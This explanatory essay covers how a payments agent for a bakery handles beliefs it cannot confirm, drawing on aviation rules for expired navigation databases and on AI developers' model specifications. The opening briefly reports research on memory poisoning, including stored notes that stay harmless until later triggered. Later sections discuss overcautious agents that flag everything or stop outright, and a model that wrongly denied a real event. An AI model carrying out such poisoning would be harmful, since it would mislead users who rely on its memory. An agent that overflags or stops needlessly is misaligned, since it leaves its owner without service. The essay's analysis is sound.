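*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving notes freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection cover only part of the problem. *MemPoison* (2026) found that filters that inspect each note as the agent saves it worked much less well when the attack went beyond directly corrupting a note. For example, some notes look harmless until a later situation triggers them.

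The bakery's software should therefore store the source of every note and check it again when making a payment. An account number from an unconfirmed email should stay blocked however many times the agent has copied it. If the email turns out to be forged, the links PACMI uses to pass doubt along can also help the software find the notes and prepared payments that depended on that email.

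## Acting and reporting when a belief cannot be confirmed

Sometimes an agent cannot confirm a belief because nobody answers its call or its lookup service is down. It must then decide what to do with a belief that may be outdated. Pilots face a similar decision when their aircraft's navigation database has expired, and aviation authorities have written rules for it.

### Flying with an expired database

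An aircraft can easily miss one of its 28-day database updates. NBAA, the US business aviation association, notes that business aircraft often make long trips to remote places without maintenance facilities or internet access.

Whether the crew may still use the database depends on the flight. Under visual flight rules, which require weather clear enough to navigate by looking outside, the FAA's *ENR 4.1 Navigation Aids* doesn't require a current database, but it advises pilots to check waypoints, the named positions along a route, against current charts. It also recommends against using an outdated moving map around critical airspace.

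For instrument flight, the same manual says the data "must be current". The FAA's *Updated Information on Navigation Database Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL) Relief*, from June 2017, is less strict. Operators can use an expired database if they first make sure it is accurate for the route, for example by comparing it with current charts. Operators should not use it if the charts for the route or the alternate airport have changed. Crews must never edit the database.

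For specialised flights, such as aerial surveys, the UK CAA's *AMC2 SPO.GEN.107 Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority* permits an expired database only under five conditions:

- The operator has confirmed that the parts needed for the flight, and for any likely change of plan, are the same in the current version.
- The crew has taken account of any related NOTAMs.
- The charts for those parts are current and have not changed since the last cycle.
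- The flight stays within the limits of the minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be out of order on the aircraft.
- The database expired no more than 28 days ago.

The FAA used to have a time limit too. From 1999 it treated an expired database like a broken instrument, according to its *Master Minimum Equipment List Policy Letter 98, Revision 1, Navigation Databases* (2017). An operator that verified the data could keep flying for 10 days and extend this once by another 10. The FAA withdrew that relief in 2017 because an expired database still works and so isn't "inoperative". Its guidance now relies on a check before the flight and sets no time limit. It warns that an outdated database limits which area-navigation procedures a crew can fly, meaning routes between stored positions rather than from beacon to beacon.

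The check covers only the data for one flight. The magazine Aviation Safety points out that an expired database may still contain the latest version of the approach a pilot wants to fly. Similarly, if the bakery's supplier list is a month old, the agent needs to confirm only the account it is about to pay.

A rule like this is useful only if people can carry out the check. In 2007 the Air Line Pilots Association complained that pilots couldn't, according to the FAA's *Use of charts to validate navigation database information* (2007). The FAA let planners move a waypoint by almost five nautical miles without renaming it. Many charts omitted the coordinates, and the database didn't store the version number of each procedure. A pilot could find the same waypoint name on the chart and in the database and still not know whether the position had changed.

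In October 2009 the FAA began printing the date of the latest amendment on new and amended approach charts. A pilot whose navigation database has expired must not use it for an approach if the date on the chart is on or after the day the database expired. An agent's notes need a similar date or version number, or there will be nothing to compare when the usual lookup fails.

The printed date has since turned out to flag data that is still good. In the FAA's *Procedure Amendment Effective Date* (2023), a representative of the chart publisher Jeppesen objected that the date changes even when an amendment, such as a new note on the chart, doesn't affect the stored data. Pilots must then reject good data or compare it item by item. FAA staff answered that they need the date for legal reasons, and the two sides still disagreed at the second meeting of 2024. Version tags on database records have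 the same weakness, because a tag can change when the data an agent uses has not.

### Four responses for an agent

The FAA also gives pilots several options when a GPS receiver will be unable to check its own position. The receiver needs extra satellites in view for this check, and software can predict when there will be too few. The pilot must then use other approved equipment, take a route where the check is available, delay the flight or cancel it.

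An agent that can't confirm a belief has a similar range. It can proceed and state the date of the belief, take a smaller or reversible action, ask a person, or stop. Its software can compare what each is expected to cost:

| Response | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Proceed | *p* · *L*, the chance that the belief is stale times the loss if it is |
| Smaller or reversible action | *p* · *ℓ* + *k*, where *ℓ* is the smaller loss and *k* the extra cost of working this way |
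| Ask a person | *c* + *r*, the cost of the person's time plus the risk that remains after the answer |
| Stop | *D*, the cost of the delay |

Suppose the bakery's lookup service fails on 13 January 2027 and will be back the next day. That day, the agent has to pay Peeters €20,000, send an invoice, and dispatch a courier for a part to repair a broken oven. Peeters's account was last confirmed six months ago. The figures are invented.

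| Belief | Proceed | Ask | Wait a day | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peeters's bank account | €2,350 | €52 | €100 late fee | Ask, then pay |
| Tax rate of 20%, under the notice delaying the rise | €0.10 | €5 | €1 | Send the invoice and list it for checking |
| Required fields of the bank's payment interface | €0.05 | €5 | €100, because the payment would be late | Send the request once the account is confirmed |
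| Opening hours of the spare-parts shop | €1.50 | €5 | €400 in lost sales | Send the courier |

The €52 covers a €15 call, a second independent call if the first is reassuring, and about €24 for the risk that both calls miss a change. For the other beliefs, an interruption costs more than the mistake it might prevent. These include the opening hours, which were worth a €0.05 lookup but are not worth a €5 phone call.

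If the bank rejects a payment request, the agent can correct it and try again. If no answer comes back, the payment may have gone through, so the agent should not resend the request until somebody has checked whether it did.

### When stopping does harm

Now suppose nobody at Peeters answers the phone, and Peeters won't deliver more flour until it receives the money. Without flour, the bakery will lose €3,000 in sales tomorrow. Stopping would then cost €3,100, including the late fee. That is more than the €2,350 expected loss from paying, so an agent that could only pay or stop would pay.

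A smaller action is better than either. If the agent buys two days' flour from a wholesaler for €300 more than usual, the total extra cost, including the late fee, is €400. Peeters can wait until somebody confirms the account. The owner should make this decision if possible, because the formula compares averages and a small bakery might not survive losing €20,000.

Stopping can also push people toward something riskier. AIN's *NBAA Asks FAA Drop New Expired Nav Database Policy* (2016) reports the business aviation group's objections to a stricter FAA policy. The group argued that grounded operators would need special permits to fly somewhere they could update the database, or might try to fly under visual rules instead. This was an interested party's prediction, and an NBAA manager later called it a "misconception" that the new policy banned expired databases, but the risk is plausible. Similarly,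 if the bakery's agent refuses to pay Peeters, the owner may copy an account number from an old invoice and pay by hand, skipping every check in the payment tool.

An agent that stops should therefore leave the task so that a person can finish it safely. For example, it can prepare a payment, block it in the payment tool, and give the owner the phone number from the original contract.

### Wording a flag

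A flag is a message that the agent could not confirm a belief. It should distinguish what the agent knows from what it failed to find. When ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" to a question about Maduro's capture, it denied an event when it only lacked information about it. A better answer would have been "I have no information after September 2024, and I haven't been able to check the news."

The difference follows from Bayes' rule. An observation changes the odds that an event happened by the ratio

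P(no record | it happened) / P(no record | it did not happen)

If an event falls after a model's knowledge cutoff, the probability of the model having no record of it is 1 whether or not it happened, so the missing record doesn't change the odds. If a working search of that morning's news found nothing, that would be evidence against the event, because the search would probably have found something so large. An agent should therefore report whether a search found nothing or failed to run. Pilots needed the same distinction in January 2023, when the FAA's notice system was down and their lists looked normal.

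GPS receivers make a similar distinction. According to the FAA, one kind of warning means that there are too few satellites to check the position, which may still be right. Another means that the receiver has found an inconsistency. At the bakery, the message "I could not check Peeters's account" means that someone needs to find another way to check it. If the message is "Peeters's account differs from the one in our notes", someone needs to investigate before anybody pays.

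A useful flag contains enough for the owner to settle the matter without repeating the agent's work.

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Belief | Peeters's account ends in 4417 |
| Date | Last confirmed on 13 July 2026 |
| Source | Phone call with Els, in sales |
| What the agent tried | Supplier lookup at 09:10 and 09:25, no response both times |
| What would settle it | A call to the number in the original contract |
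| What depends on it | €20,000, due today. The payment is ready but blocked |
| If nobody replies | The payment stays blocked, and a €100 late fee applies |

When an agent reports a belief it cannot confirm, the date it gives must be when the belief was last confirmed, not when the note was written. The date also does little good if the rest of the sentence presents the belief as current. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, rejects an example answer that Paraguay's population "is currently 6,109,644, according to the 2022 national census". The answer names its source and year, but "currently" presents an old figure as today's. In the preferred answer, the model searches the web and gives a newer estimate with its date.

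The agent also has to give a warning before it acts. If it pays the wrong account and adds "this may be out of date", the bakery loses as much money as it would without the warning. Stating the date of a belief is enough for an invoice, which the bakery can correct later, but not for a payment.

### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists outdated information among the causes of uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, a model should express uncertainty whenever this would or should change what the user does. It should be more explicit when it is less certain or when a mistake would do more harm. The spec ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

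The ranking has no numbers, so it doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a confident right answer scores 10, a hedged right answer 8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −5 and a confident wrong answer −20. If *q* is the chance that the answer is right, a hedged answer beats no answer when 8*q* > 5(1 − *q*), which means *q* is above about 38 percent. A confident answer beats a hedged one when 2*q* > 15(1 − *q*), which means *q* is above about 88 percent. If the penalties for wrong answers are ten times as large, these thresholds rise to about 86 and 99 percent. A model that is 90 percent sure should then state the parts shop's opening hours plainly, but hedge about a supplier's account number if a mistake there would be ten times as harmful.

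OpenAI wants models to default to everyday phrases such as "If my information is up to date" and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. Such phrases suit a conversation but leave out the date and source that the bakery's owner needs, so the operator should explicitly ask for both.

OpenAI asks that agents work within an agreed scope that covers what they may do, what they may spend and when they must pause. Within that scope, an agent should prefer actions that are easy to reverse and try to fill gaps from files or the web before asking the user. It can begin preliminary work while it waits for an answer. When it asks the user to confirm a sensitive action, it should state what information it will send, who will receive it, and whether anything about the recipient or the request looks wrong. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in fields such as "max_cost" and "latest_time", which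 software can enforce. The bakery could set a €500 limit on payments to any account that nobody has confirmed in the past week.

OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to requests that may rest on an outdated assumption, such as "pay Peeters into the usual account".

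In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, and hopes that Claude will understand a situation well enough to work out suitable rules itself. Judgment can cover cases that nobody foresaw, such as buying flour elsewhere while a payment is on hold. But an operator can't easily predict which actions a model will judge acceptable, so the payment tool should enforce the limit on large payments.

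### How often models comply

OpenAI measured how well its models follow the Model Spec in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), using 596 short conversations covering 225 requirements. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 7, and only a median score of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent.

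GPT-5 Thinking also scored the replies and may have favoured its own. The researchers warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they don't reflect how important or common each situation is. The tests show some improvement since GPT-4o, but they leave out agents that take actions, so they don't show how often a current agent would block a payment it could not confirm.

LLMLagBench provides more direct evidence. When questioned about events after their knowledge ended, Claude Sonnet 4 mostly declined to answer, while gpt-oss-120b mostly answered. Both are older models and the questions were about news, so an operator should test the agent it plans to use.

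Such a test needs a different standard from the tests of notices. With the lookup service switched off, the agent can't know which beliefs are stale, so a flag shouldn't count as wrong just because the belief later proves correct. The tester should instead check whether the agent blocks the €20,000 payment, sends the invoice, and gives the right date and source in each flag.

### The cost of too many flags

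If that test is carelessly designed, an agent could pass it by flagging everything. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". OpenAI offers no measurements, but the danger is familiar from aviation, where crews have overlooked a critical notice in a long briefing. Some models flag far too much, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in Brooker's NOTAM tests.

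Minor flags can cost more than they save even if reading them takes no time. Let *V* be the expected loss that important flags could prevent and *v* the loss that minor ones could prevent. If the owner acts on a share *r* of flags without the minor ones and a smaller share *r′* with them, adding the minor flags is worthwhile only when

*r′* · *v* > (*r* − *r′*) · *V*

Suppose the agent flags two large payments a month, each with an expected loss of €2,350, and the owner acts on 95 percent of such flags. The operator then adds 100 flags a month about minor matters, each with an expected loss of €1.50, and the owner now acts on only 80 percent of all flags. The new flags save €120 a month, but acting on fewer payment flags costs €705. The fall from 95 to 80 percent is a guess, and an operator could measure it by recording how many flags the owner opens and acts on.

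Developers also face pressure to reduce warnings. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing, in response to user feedback. Removing needless caveats makes the rest easier to notice, but an update could also remove caveats that matter. After changing models, the bakery should rerun its test with the lookup service off and compare the new model's flags with the old one's.

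The bakery's agent should interrupt the owner only when the expected loss outweighs the disruption. It can put other unconfirmed beliefs in one daily list, grouped by cause, so that an outage affecting 40 beliefs produces a single entry. When the service returns, software should check those beliefs, remove the ones it can settle, and leave the owner only those that still need a decision.
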